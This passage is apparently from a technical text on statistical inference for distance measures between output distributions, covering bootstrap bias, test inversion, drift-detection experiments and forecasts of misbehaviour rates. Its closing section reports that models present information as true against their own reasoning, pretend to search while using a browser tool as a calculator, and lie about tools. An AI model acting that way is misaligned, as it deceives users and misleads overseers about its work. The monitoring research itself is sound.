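For shift A, the squared-L2 gradient g is (0.08, −0.08, 0, 0, 0), so Var(g) is 0.0047 and Var(h) is 0.0050. With 1,000 responses per batch, the standard error is √(0.0096/1,000) ≈ 0.0031, almost as large as the squared distance.

| | Shift A | Shift B |
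|---|---|---|
| Squared L2 | 0.0032 | 0.0032 |
| Standard error, 1,000 per batch | 0.0031 | 0.0020 |
| Cosine distance | 0.0034 | 0.0025 |
| Standard error, 1,000 per batch | 0.0032 | 0.0013 |

With 10,000 responses per batch, the standard error of squared L2 for shift A falls to 0.00098, and the 95% interval is 0.0032 ± 1.96 × 0.00098, or 0.0013 to 0.0051. Taking square roots gives an L2 distance between about 0.036 and 0.072, so even with 20,000 responses in total, the upper end of the interval is twice the lower end.

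### Why the formula fails near zero

Both gradients are zero when p equals q, because a distance of zero is a minimum. The delta method then gives a standard error of zero, although the estimate still varies. The remaining error comes from the squares of the sampling errors, so it is never negative and does not follow a normal distribution. Chen and Fang (2019), in *Inference on Functionals under First Order Degeneracy*, point out that the usual interval becomes a single point, which generally misses the true value.

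In practice, the analyst calculates the gradient from observed shares, which almost never match exactly, so the standard error is positive but reflects mostly noise. Suppose a model has five equally common response types and nothing changes. A 95% delta-method interval should then wrongly exclude zero 5% of the time. In large batches, the interval for the plug-in L2 distance does so 43% of the time, while the interval for its square, calculated from the same data, does so only 0.4% of the time.

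Total variation has a different problem, an upward bias that persists even when the overall distance is well above zero. The absolute value |pᵢ − qᵢ| has a kink at zero, so noise can only add to the contribution of a category whose share has not changed. Shift A leaves three of the five response types unchanged, and with 1,000 responses per batch those three add about 0.011 to a true total variation of 0.04. That bias is about half a standard error, and larger batches don't change this ratio because both shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Wasserstein-1 has similar kinks where the cumulative shares are equal.

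### The bootstrap adds the noise twice

The bootstrap seems to avoid these formulas. The analyst draws n responses with replacement from the reference batch and m from the test batch, recomputes the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a percentile interval.

However, the observed batches already contain sampling noise, which inflates the distance between them, and resampling adds about as much again. For shift A with 1,000 responses per batch, the true squared L2 is 0.0032. Sampling raises it to 0.0044 on average, and resampling raises it to 0.0055. The table shows the square roots of such averages:

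| | True L2 | Typical estimate | Typical bootstrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0 | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Shift A | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.074 |

A percentile interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a shift. A resampled distance is zero only if all five counts match, and even two batches drawn from identical probabilities match exactly about once in 400,000 draws. The lower end of the interval is therefore above zero whether or not the model has changed.

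Larger batches don't solve this problem. Chen and Fang prove that when the gradient vanishes, the standard bootstrap gives the wrong distribution unless the second-order term vanishes too. The gradient at the observed shares isn't zero even though the true gradient is, so the bootstrap simulates a model that has shifted slightly. For squared L2 with no shift, the variance across resamples averages three times the true variance.

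For smooth distances, Chen and Fang extend a correction by Babu that subtracts the gradient term from each resampled value. For squared L2, this leaves the squared length of (p̂* − q̂*) − (p̂ − q̂), where the stars mark resampled shares. These values show how large the squared distance gets by chance, so they provide a valid threshold for a test of "no shift". They don't provide a confidence interval after a real shift, because the gradient term is then the main source of error.

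*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) gives an example of bootstrap bias. Tanner sampled 50 answers to each of three questions from Ada, an agent that runs on Claude Sonnet and receives a long description of its identity. He treated each distinct ten-token opening as a category and calculated the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each pair of questions. Magnitude, a summary of the three distances, was 1.6044 in a short context and fell to 1.5875 and 1.5888 in two longer ones. The bootstrap means for the longer contexts were higher than these values, at 1.5907 and 1.5914.

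Resampling 50 answers usually drops some openings, including ones that two questions share, so the resampled batches overlap less and the distances grow. Here the bias works against the reported decrease. Subtracting the bootstrap's excess from the first estimate would lower it further, to 1.5843.

The intervals for the five distances that fell all end at exactly 0.8326, the maximum for this measure, so the bootstrap is limited at the top much as it is at zero. The interval for magnitude ends at 1.6023, and Tanner calls the decrease significant because this is below the short-context value. But magnitude reaches 1.6044 only when no two questions share an opening, so a single shared opening is enough to bring it below that value. It would be more useful to test whether questions shared openings more often in the long contexts than in the short one.

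Tanner later found that the decrease came from the padding, which repeated one block of text to lengthen the context. Varied text produced no measurable change up to 150,000 tokens. A confidence interval accounts for sampling noise but not for such flaws in the design.

### Intervals of zero width

In the short context, all of Tanner's resamples gave a magnitude of 1.6044, so the interval had zero width. The answers to the three questions had no opening in common, and resampling can't create one that is missing from the data. Suppose one opening begins every answer to the first question and 3% of answers to the second. A sample of 50 answers to the second question would miss it 22% of the time. Tanner's control experiment with 200 answers per question is better evidence, since a sample that large would miss the opening only 0.2% of the time. If a behaviour never appears in n independent responses,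 its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence.

An interval of [0, 0] can also indicate a problem in the calculation. In *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, Maiorano (2026) had language models play app users and report what frustrated them, then compared their complaints with real app reviews. The comparison used weighted Jaccard, a similarity measure that divides the sum of the smaller counts in each category by the sum of the larger counts, so 0 means no overlap. An embedding model assigned 200 reviews from each source to categories, and the estimates for three sources were 0.119, 0.087 and 0.128. But the value was 0 in all 50 bootstrap resamples for each source.

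Maiorano concludes that the estimates are unstable under resampling, but sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. If the bootstrap resampled the same 200 reviews, even an overlap that depended on a single review would appear in about 63% of resamples. The chance of it being absent from all 50 is less than 1 in 10²¹. The two calculations more likely differed in some other way, such as how they scaled the counts.

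### Correcting the bias

For squared L2, the simplest remedy is to centre the interval on the original corrected estimate, which subtracts the expected noise, and to take only the standard error from the bootstrap. Recomputing the corrected estimate in every resample removes only the noise that resampling added, so the bootstrap values centre on the uncorrected estimate (0.0044 for shift A) instead of the corrected one (0.0032). With 1,000 responses per batch, the remedy gives an interval for shift A that includes zero and extends to an L2 distance of about 0.10. The interval's shape is still wrong when the true distance is near zero.

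When no formula for the bias exists, the bootstrap can estimate it as the average resampled distance minus the original estimate. Subtracting this bias works reasonably well for shift A, where it lowers the typical L2 estimate from 0.066 to 0.058. When there is no shift, the true distance is zero, but the correction only lowers the estimate from 0.034 to about 0.020.

Researchers who study school segregation face the same problem. Their dissimilarity index is the total variation distance between two groups of pupils' distributions over schools, so it is above zero even when pupils are assigned to schools at random. Allen, Burgess and colleagues (2015) derive several bias adjustments for the index in *More reliable inference for the dissimilarity index of segregation*, and show that bootstrap methods can considerably improve the error rates and power of tests on its size.

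### Resampling fewer responses

The analyst can also draw resamples much smaller than the original batches, so that the original noise is small by comparison, and then rescale the results to the original batch size. Statisticians call this the m-out-of-n bootstrap, or subsampling if the resamples are drawn without replacement. Suppose each batch has 1,000 responses and the distribution has not shifted. Resamples of 100 add about 0.0113 to squared L2, ten times the 0.0011 already present in the data.

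Drawing bootstrap resamples smaller than the original batches also helps when a distance has kinks, points where it isn't differentiable. *Inference for Empirical Wasserstein Distances on Finite Spaces* (2016) shows that the ordinary bootstrap fails for Wasserstein distances between distributions over finitely many categories. Smaller resamples work if their size grows with the batch size but shrinks toward zero as a fraction of it. For normal distributions, *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance* (2015) finds that full-size resamples are valid when the two distributions differ, but that smaller ones are necessary when they are equal. An analyst looking for a shift doesn't know in advance whether the distributions differ.

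The theory does not determine how small the resamples should be for a particular dataset. *Weak Limits of Parameter Estimation in Strongly Identifiable Mixture Models* (2026) describes the trade-off for a related bootstrap. Smaller resamples reduce the influence of errors in the original estimate but may approximate the large-sample distribution less well. In the running example, many resamples of size 100 would contain no invented tool results.

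*Estimation and inference for the Wasserstein distance between mixing measures* (2022) reports that the m-out-of-n bootstrap seemed to perform worse in simulations than its alternatives. One alternative resamples only the errors in the shares and puts them into a formula for how the distance responds to them. For total variation, the formula adds or subtracts the errors in categories that have changed and adds the absolute values of the errors in the rest, so the analyst has to decide which categories have changed. Chen and Fang warn that when the function has a kink, tests based on smaller resamples can be invalid because the approximation is not equally good for all small shifts.

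### Inverting a test

An interval can also consist of all the distances that a test does not reject. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, provide a suitable test of whether a distance is at least ε. It works for L2 and also for measures with kinks, such as L1:

1. Compute the observed distance. If it is ε or more, the test cannot reject a true distance of at least ε.
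2. Otherwise, find the two probability vectors exactly ε apart that make the observed counts most likely.
3. Draw many pairs of batches from those two vectors and compute their distances.
4. Reject a distance of at least ε if the observed distance is below the lowest 5% of the simulated ones.

The smallest ε that the test rejects is an approximate 95% upper limit on the true distance. The simulated batches contain sampling noise only once, as the real ones do, so this method doesn't count the noise twice as the ordinary bootstrap does. It is most useful after a permutation test has found no shift, because the team can then report how large a shift could still be consistent with the data. For a two-sided interval, the analyst runs a second test in the opposite direction and uses a 2.5% error rate for each test.

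The method needs new simulations for every candidate ε, and it is conservative where the distance has a kink, as L1 does when a category has the same share in both distributions. Bastian and colleagues simulated the L1 test with six categories and a true distance exactly at the threshold. The test rejected close to 5% of the time when every category's share differed between the two distributions, and slightly less often when one category had the same share in both. In the second case, the upper limit would be slightly too high.

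Replacing the simulations with a normal approximation brings back the problem near zero. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) warns that an MMD test based on this approximation can declare two distributions equivalent too often when the tolerated distance is small. The paper instead uses a bootstrap to estimate how far each sample lies from the distribution it was drawn from, and proves that the resulting test is well calibrated.

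### Bounds for any batch size

Finite-sample bounds require only independent responses and work even when p equals q. For one batch of n responses in k categories, a bound by Weissman and colleagues says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the L1 distance between the observed and true shares is at most

√( 2 ln((2ᵏ − 2)/δ) / n )

The corresponding bound for L2 does not depend on the number of categories:

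(1 + √ln(1/δ)) / √n

The 1 covers the average error, which is at most 1/√n. The other term covers variation around that average, which is limited because replacing one response moves the observed shares by at most √2/n.

To get a 95% interval, the analyst sets δ to 0.025 for each batch and adds the two bounds. By the triangle inequality, the observed distance differs from the true distance by at most this sum. For L2, applying the same argument to both batches at once gives a smaller bound of (√2 + √(2 ln 20))/√n, where n is the number of responses in each batch.

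The table shows the resulting L2 intervals if the observed distance happens to equal the true distance for shift A:

| Method | 1,000 per batch | 10,000 per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method on squared L2 | 0 to 0.096 | 0.036 to 0.072 |
| Separate bounds for the two batches | 0 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.115 |
| One bound for both batches | 0 to 0.18 | 0.018 to 0.095 |

The guarantee makes the interval about twice as wide at 10,000 responses, even with the better bound. For total variation, the L1 bounds give a margin of ±0.038 at that sample size, which is about three times the delta method's margin and barely small enough to separate shift A, at 0.04, from zero.

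### Resampling whole conversations

All these calculations assume that responses are independent. If some are related, such as those from one conversation, resamples should keep them together, as should the shuffles of a permutation test. Suppose each batch of 1,000 responses comes from 50 conversations of 20 responses, and the correlation within a conversation is 0.2. The variance of each share is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be with independent responses, so the batch estimates each share only as precisely as about 208 independent responses would.

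Clustering also invalidates the usual bias correction. With no shift, noise adds about 0.0054 to squared L2, but the formula for independent responses subtracts only 0.0011. The remaining 0.0043 corresponds to an L2 distance of 0.066, which is larger than shift A. The solution is to estimate squared L2 from matching pairs, as in the collision count, but leave out all pairs from the same conversation.

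The right unit to resample depends on what the analyst wants to generalize to. If the question concerns only a fixed list of prompts, resampling the responses within each prompt is enough. If the prompts represent a wider population, the analyst should resample prompts and keep all the responses to each prompt, from both batches, together.

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this choice matters. The study compared ten language models with 52 respondents to a 2010 Korean survey about instant noodles. Each respondent answered questions about 12 promotions (three brands, each with four types of offer). The team measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between human and model answers for each promotion, averaged the 12 values, and resampled the promotions to get an interval.

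This bootstrap averages 12 fixed numbers, so it doesn't add noise a second time, but the noise already in each number remains. With only 12 values, its intervals are also about 15% narrower than standard ones based on the t distribution. More seriously, the intervals measure variation between promotions but don't account for which 52 people happened to take part. Resampling people, with each person's 12 answers kept together, would include that variation.

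With three brands to choose from, sampling noise in 52 human answers would produce a divergence of up to about 0.007 even for a model that gave the true probabilities (using base-2 logarithms, which match the published values). The best model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a divergence of 0.014 with an interval of 0.007 to 0.022, so as much as half of its measured distance could be noise. Its advantage over a baseline that ignores the promotion, at 0.074, is much too large for this noise to explain.

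Moon and colleagues' conclusion that no model beats the baseline on whether people would buy at all is less secure. With only 52 respondents, even a perfect model of consumers in general would probably lose to the baseline. Such a model would have an average divergence of about 0.004, compared with 0.003 for Gemini-2.5-Pro (interval 0.002 to 0.005) and 0.001 for the baseline. The baseline has an advantage because it pools answers from the same 52 people, so anything unusual about them appears in both the baseline and the target and largely cancels.

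### Comparing two distances

Two distances can differ even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose two candidate updates both turn direct answers into answers with a caveat, one for 4% of all responses and the other for 6%. With 5,000 responses per batch, the 95% interval for squared L2 is 0.0005 to 0.0059 for the first update and 0.0031 to 0.0113 for the second. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the distances, 0.0040, has an interval of 0.0003 to 0.0077, which excludes zero.

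This interval is relatively narrow because both updates share a reference batch. If that batch happens to contain too many direct answers, both distances come out too large, and much of the error cancels in the difference. Treating the two distances as independent would give an interval of −0.0009 to 0.0089, which includes zero, and the difference would go undetected.

A paired bootstrap preserves this connection. In each round, the analyst resamples the reference batch once, resamples each test batch, computes both distances and records the difference. If both updates answered the same prompts and the analyst is resampling prompts, each round should use the same selection of prompts for both. Moon and colleagues could compare models this way by drawing one set of promotions per round. On brand choice, Llama-3.2-11B had a divergence of 0.030 (interval 0.019 to 0.041) and Qwen3-VL-30B had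 one of 0.040 (interval 0.024 to 0.058). The separate intervals are not enough to tell which model is closer to people, because the same promotions may have been difficult for both.

Taking a difference also removes most of the plug-in bias in squared L2 if the test batches are the same size. If they differ in size, the remaining bias makes the update with the smaller batch appear to have shifted more. In the running example, with 200 responses for one update and 1,000 for the other, the gap in squared L2 is about 0.0023 even if neither update changes anything. The analyst should therefore compare corrected estimates when batch sizes differ. The ordinary bootstrap is again unreliable if both updates may have changed nothing, because the gradient of the difference would then also vanish.

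## Experiments that compare the measures

Experiments on distance measures usually test either how well a measure detects a shift at a given false-alarm rate or how well it predicts harm, such as lost accuracy. A measure can be good at one and poor at the other. If a model starts ending every answer with "Hope this helps!", almost any comparison of the texts will detect the change, although the answers are as accurate as before. A fall in accuracy from 90% to 88% may matter to users, but a test on 200 responses per batch would usually miss it.

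A fair comparison of detection requires the same false-alarm rate for every measure. Gao and colleagues set this rate to 5% for all five tests in Model Equality Testing.

### PSI, KL and Jensen-Shannon

Karasan and Hekimoğlu compared three f-divergences on samples from two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means 0.25 apart. They grouped the values into ten bins and reported a shift when a measure exceeded the 5% critical value given by its chi-squared limit. If each bin holds an equal share of the reference distribution, the total variation distance for this shift is about 0.10.

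| Values per batch | Power: PSI | Power: KL | Power: Jensen-Shannon | False alarms: PSI | False alarms: KL | False alarms: Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32.3% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 400 | 56.5% | 57.4% | 55.4% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| 600 | 84.7% | 85.3% | 84.8% | 4.3% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 800 | 84.3% | 84.5% | 83.9% | 4.4% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% |

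At 200 values per batch, Jensen-Shannon has about five percentage points less power than PSI and KL. Karasan and Hekimoğlu present this as a trade-off and recommend Jensen-Shannon where false alarms cause serious problems. But the thresholds gave equal false-alarm rates only in theory, and the actual rates ranged from 4.3% to 6.1%. For a shift of this size, each extra point of false alarms adds about three points of power, so the differences in false-alarm rate alone should put PSI about 4 points ahead of Jensen-Shannon and KL about 6 points ahead. The actual leads were 5.0 and 4.6 points, so the three measures would probably have performed about equally well with properly matched thresholds. Theory also predicts this, because the f-divergences share a common form for small shifts.

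Karasan and Hekimoğlu caution that Jensen-Shannon's low false-alarm rate may come from a poor chi-squared approximation in small samples, and they suggest setting the threshold by resampling. A permutation test would do this for all three measures.

The effect of sample size is less clear, because power hardly differs between 600 and 800 values. When the batches differ in size, power is higher with 600 values in the second batch than with 800, for every measure and every size of the first batch. Perhaps the simulation drew one set of values for each size and kept reusing it, so that the shift was larger at some sizes than at others. The noncentrality formula gives a cleaner estimate of the sample size needed for 80% power, about 530 values per batch.

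The study also compared the default probabilities from three credit-risk models. For the closest pair of models, the raw values were very different, at 0.28 for PSI and 0.03 for Jensen-Shannon. Dividing each value by its critical value brings the measures much closer, at 2.8 for PSI, 3.0 for KL and 2.5 for Jensen-Shannon. For the pair furthest apart, these ratios are 19.6, 19.9 and 15.8. Jensen-Shannon's ratio is lower there because the measure grows more slowly when shifts are large, but tests using any of the three measures reject "no shift" for every pair.

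### Thirty days of monitoring

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, compared PSI with four other detectors on census data with 14 features. The first, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test, uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, one feature at a time. The second, least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates the squared L2 distance between two density functions. The third is the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, and the fourth is a classifier trained to distinguish the new batch from the reference data.

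To count false alarms, Singh drew a batch from the unchanged data on each of 30 days. To measure detection, Singh then gradually raised people's ages by up to 20 years over ten days. The table gives averages over five runs with 200 people per batch. The last three columns show the share of drift days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | Alarm rule | False-alarm days out of 30 | Shift of 5 years | Shift of 10 years | Shift of 20 years |
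|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | above 0.2 | 1.6 | 40% | 66% | 84% |
| KS | nominal 5% test | 0.2 | 30% | 68% | 90% |
| LSDD | nominal 5% test | 0.2 | 8% | 48% | 74% |
| Classifier | AUC of 0.6 or more | 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | nominal 5% test | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At these thresholds, PSI detected the smallest shift more often than KS did, but it also raised eight times as many false alarms, so its higher detection rate does not show that it is more sensitive. The results at 20 years are better evidence that KS is more sensitive, because KS detected the shift more often and raised fewer false alarms.

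PSI raised false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on 29 days with 100, on about 12 with 150 and on none with 300 or more. The chi-squared limit implies that sampling noise in ten equally full bins would produce only about 7 false-alarm days at 100 people, even if any of the 14 features could trigger an alarm. Many census features have too few distinct values for equally full bins, and PSI is very unstable when a bin is nearly empty.

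The nominal 5% tests probably did not run at 5% either. Singh ran them with and without a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, and concludes that the correction reduces both false alarms and sensitivity. However, the published false-alarm counts are the same with and without it. Over all ten batch sizes, MMD raised 9 false alarms in 1,500 days. A 5% test should raise about 75, and one at the corrected level of 0.7% about 10, so both versions may have used the corrected level.

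A strict threshold could explain part of MMD's failure to detect any shift. Singh blames the default kernel settings, and the scale of the features may also have contributed. The listed preprocessing steps do not include rescaling, and one census feature, a survey weight, has values in the hundreds of thousands. With a Gaussian kernel on the raw values, a 20-year difference in age would hardly affect the similarity between two people.

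Assuming the ages rose by the same amount each day, the delays before the first alarm imply that KS detected the shift when it reached about 4 years, whatever the shift's final size. PSI detected it at between 3 and 5 years, and the classifier at about 12. The experiment suits KS particularly well because it moves a single ordered feature in one direction. KS and PSI examine each feature separately, so neither can detect a change that affects only which values occur together.

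### Plankton: which distance follows the loss of accuracy?

In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) studied images from an underwater camera in a Swiss lake. One of their classifiers was 92% accurate on held-out images from the original dataset but only 77% accurate on images from ten other days, even though the camera, its position and its depth had not changed.

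They described each image by 67 features, such as size, shape and colour, and reduced these to fewer, uncorrelated components. For each plankton class, they measured the distance between the training images' histogram and the new images' histogram for every component. They then compared the average distance with the fall in the F1 score, which combines the share of a class that the classifier finds with the share of images it assigns to that class that belong there. Hellinger distance correlated better with this fall than KL or a measure they call Wasserstein distance did. They set no alarm thresholds, so the experiment doesn't show which measure detects shifts best.

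It doesn't test a transport distance either, because its formula for Wasserstein distance averages |pᵢ − qᵢ| over the bins and ignores how far apart the bins are. For a fixed number of bins, that is total variation multiplied by a constant. The result therefore favours Hellinger over total variation and KL, but doesn't show how Wasserstein-1 would have performed.

Part of Hellinger's correlation may come from class size. With ten equally common bins and a very large training set, noise alone gives a Hellinger distance of about 0.46 for a class with 10 new images and about 0.11 for one with 100. Chen and colleagues exclude classes with fewer than 10 images, but the remaining classes can still differ greatly in noise. They also note that the F1 score tends to be artificially low for rare classes. Rare classes could therefore have both large distances and large falls in F1 even if their appearance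 had not changed.

The study also separates changes in the mix of classes from changes within them. Suppose a classifier recognises 95% of one class and 80% of another, and the first class's share falls from 70% to 30% while the second's rises from 30% to 70%. If each class looks as it did before, accuracy should fall from 90.5% to 84.5%. Chen and colleagues made this calculation for each of the ten days, and the actual accuracy was consistently lower than predicted. The gap between predicted and actual accuracy was about as large as the whole loss of accuracy, so most of the loss came from changes in how the plankton looked. A distance between vectors of class shares cannot measure such changes directly.

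In ordinary monitoring, the new images are unlabelled, so a team cannot compute the distances class by class. When Chen and colleagues compared all the images together instead, the Hellinger distance no longer correlated well with the drop in either F1 or accuracy. They conclude that a confident forecast for unlabelled data would take more work and more data.

### Heart scans: the best measure depends on the features

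In *Domain Shift in Echocardiography*, Elyasi, Dadashi Serej and colleagues (2026) compared five measures on six datasets of heart ultrasound images. They tested whether the distance between two datasets predicts how well a network trained on one works on the other. For each of five datasets, they trained a network to outline the left ventricle and tested it on the other datasets. They scored the results with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true outlines and is 1 for a perfect match.

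Besides Wasserstein-1, squared MMD, KL and Jensen-Shannon, they used the central moment discrepancy (CMD), which adds up the differences between two distributions' means, variances and higher moments. The table shows how well three of the measures predicted the Dice score of each pair of datasets from the other 14 pairs. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average.

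| Features | Wasserstein-1 | Squared MMD | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptors of the whole image | 0.07 | 0.25 | −0.26 |
| The same, after standardizing brightness | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| Features from an autoencoder | 0.59 | 0.46 | −0.13 |
| Features from the outlining network | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.32 |

Of the three measures, CMD was the best for one set of features and the worst for the other three sets. Changing the features often mattered more than changing the measure, and the best predictions used features from the network whose errors were being predicted. Those features reflect what matters for the task, whereas an autoencoder also has to represent details that do not affect the outline.

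Some measures performed almost equally well with the autoencoder's features, where the correlation with the Dice score was −0.835 for Jensen-Shannon, −0.834 for KL and −0.830 for both Wasserstein-1 and squared MMD. Jensen-Shannon and KL did this well even though they were calculated crudely, by averaging the histograms of all features before comparing datasets. Opposite changes in two features can cancel in such an average, just as they do when an analyst pools prompts.

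These results depend heavily on one dataset, CAMUS, which was in all five of the pairs with the lowest Dice scores. Without it, the R² of Wasserstein-1 falls from 0.85 to 0.37 for the outlining network and from 0.59 to −0.16 for the autoencoder, and the best R² for CMD falls from 0.64 to −0.64. The 15 pairs also share datasets, so they are not independent. Elyasi and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and set no alarm thresholds.

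The study gives two reasons why distance and harm can diverge. One is that harm depends on the direction of transfer, while most distances do not. A network trained on CAMUS had a Dice score of 0.51 on EchoNet-Dynamic, while one trained on EchoNet-Dynamic scored 0.79 on CAMUS. A symmetric distance gives the same value for both cases. The analysis avoided this problem by averaging the two directions where both were available, but a team deploying a model needs to know the harm in one specific direction.

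An obvious difference between datasets may also have little effect on a model's performance. A simple classifier could identify which dataset an image came from with a balanced accuracy of 97%, yet a network trained on the Unity dataset scored 0.91 on the HMC-QU dataset, compared with 0.92 on Unity. With enough images, a detection test would report a shift between these datasets, even though the shift barely affected the network's score.

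### Finding the nearest match

A third use of distances is retrieval, finding the closest of several candidates. *Learnware for CSI Feedback* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose among small models that compress wireless channel information, each trained for a different environment. A base station summarises its local signals as a probability vector, which gives the share whose strongest component lies in each direction. A central repository compares this vector with the vectors for its models' training data and returns the best-matching model. The method's selection accuracy is above 90%.

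This retrieval result is some evidence that a small distance goes with good performance, but it is little evidence of how well the measure detects shift. Retrieval always returns the closest candidate, so it needs no threshold and cannot raise a false alarm. Noise that adds the same amount to every distance doesn't change which candidate is closest, but it can make a detection test useless. A measure can therefore be excellent for retrieval and still need far more data than another measure to detect a shift.

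Some weaknesses of a distance measure can matter more in retrieval than in detection. Suppose all signals at a new site leave in one direction. One model's training signals all left in the neighbouring direction, and another's were spread evenly over ten distant directions. The L2 distance is 1.41 to the first model and 1.05 to the second, so retrieval by L2 returns the second model only because its training signals were more spread out. The cosine distance is 1 for both, so it doesn't distinguish them. Retrieval by Wasserstein-1 returns the first model. In detection, all three distances would be large enough to raise an alarm.

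### Forecasting how often a model misbehaves

In June 2026, OpenAI published two studies that compare vectors of behaviour rates from different sources. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next answer. They used the rate of each misbehaviour in these answers as their forecast of its rate after the new model's release. For GPT-5.4, they forecast 20 rates and compared them with the rates in about 700,000 real conversations.

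Their main measure divides the larger of two rates by the smaller, so a value of 2 means a forecast was too high or too low by a factor of two. They add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total to avoid dividing by zero. They do not use L2 or cosine distance.

The formal tests used the negative log-likelihood, which measures how improbable the observed count is under the forecast rate. Per response, it exceeds its lowest possible value by exactly the KL divergence between the observed distribution (rate, 1 − rate) and the forecast one. The tests therefore compare KL divergences one behaviour at a time, which is valid for rates that overlap.

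The main test was whether simulation gives better forecasts than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2. The published rates also make it possible to calculate distances between the whole vectors:

| Distance from GPT-5.4's actual rates | Simulation | GPT-5.2's rates |
|---|---|---|
| L2, in cases per 100,000 responses | 225 | 162 |
| Cosine distance | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| KL, added up over the 20 behaviours | 0.0023 | 0.0017 |
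| Typical factor (geometric mean) | 1.75 | 1.80 |

By L2 distance, cosine distance and KL, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 predicts GPT-5.4's behaviour better than simulation does. By the typical factor, simulation is slightly better. The disagreement is due to one behaviour, presenting information as true while the model's reasoning indicates otherwise. GPT-5.4 did this in 322 of every 100,000 responses, compared with 268 for GPT-5.2 and 127 predicted by the simulation. When this behaviour is excluded, simulation is better by the first three measures too, with an L2 distance of 111 compared with 153 for assuming no change.

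The formal test was just as sensitive to this behaviour. The team averaged the differences in negative log-likelihood across the 20 behaviours, then recalculated the average with every possible combination of signs reversed to see how often it would favour simulation at least as strongly by chance. The p-value was 0.66, so the test did not support simulation. It had been 0.20 before the team corrected a transcription error in the GPT-5.2 rate for this same behaviour.

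Simulation did better on large changes. For 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer to the actual new rate than the GPT-5.2 rate was. But selecting the large changes after seeing the results puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, because that forecast is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 in every selected case.

A fairer comparison is with a set of difficult prompts, which had provoked misbehaviour before. Over three model releases, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, and the difficult prompts predicted 7. In three of their six misses, the difficult prompts produced no extremist content from either model and so gave no prediction. Without those three cases, simulation was right on 9 out of 10 changes and the difficult prompts on 7.

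Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 forecasts. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because some behaviours are much more common than others in every model, so assuming no change also gives a high correlation. For GPT-5.4's 20 rates, the correlation is 0.88 when the predictions come from simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are used as the predictions.

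The error bars show one binomial standard error, which is about 2 cases per 100,000 for a rate of 35 per 100,000. They account for sampling noise but not for variation over time. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed between successive models, although updates to the system prompt may have contributed to this variation. A difference well outside the error bars may therefore not be due to a new model.

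Another comparison measures errors caused by the simulation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations, then compared the rates of behaviors in the new answers with the actual rates. Some differed greatly, even though the model was the same, because the simulation did not reproduce the real software exactly. This seems to be the main reason for their worst forecast, which concerned "calculator hacking", the use of a browser tool as a calculator while pretending to search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35. By contrast, using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's changed no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. A monitor that compared simulated answers with real ones could therefore report a shift in an unchanged model.

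For coding agents, the team tested how realistic the simulation was by asking a language model judge to tell real continuations from simulated ones. With a basic simulator of the agents' tools, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had the original conversation, the code and other records, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Another judge might find differences this one missed.

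In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replaced OpenAI's private conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. They had each of five OpenAI models generate new answers to about 100,000 of its conversations, and compared the rates of 19 misbehaviours with the rates in real use.

For 95% of the predictions, the actual rate was within a factor of 11 of the predicted rate. This range describes errors across all models and behaviours, and is not a confidence interval for any one rate. The overall correlation was 0.65, but it again mixes common behaviours with rare ones, so Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models separately for each behaviour, by WildChat rate and by actual rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, with a p-value of 0.00002 in a permutation test. The public data therefore contain information about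 which models misbehave more, as well as which behaviours are common.

Neither OpenAI study sets an alarm threshold, so neither shows which measure would detect a change in these rates soonest. The WildChat forecasts were much less accurate for the six behaviours most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. The multiplicative errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give a model few opportunities to misbehave in these ways.
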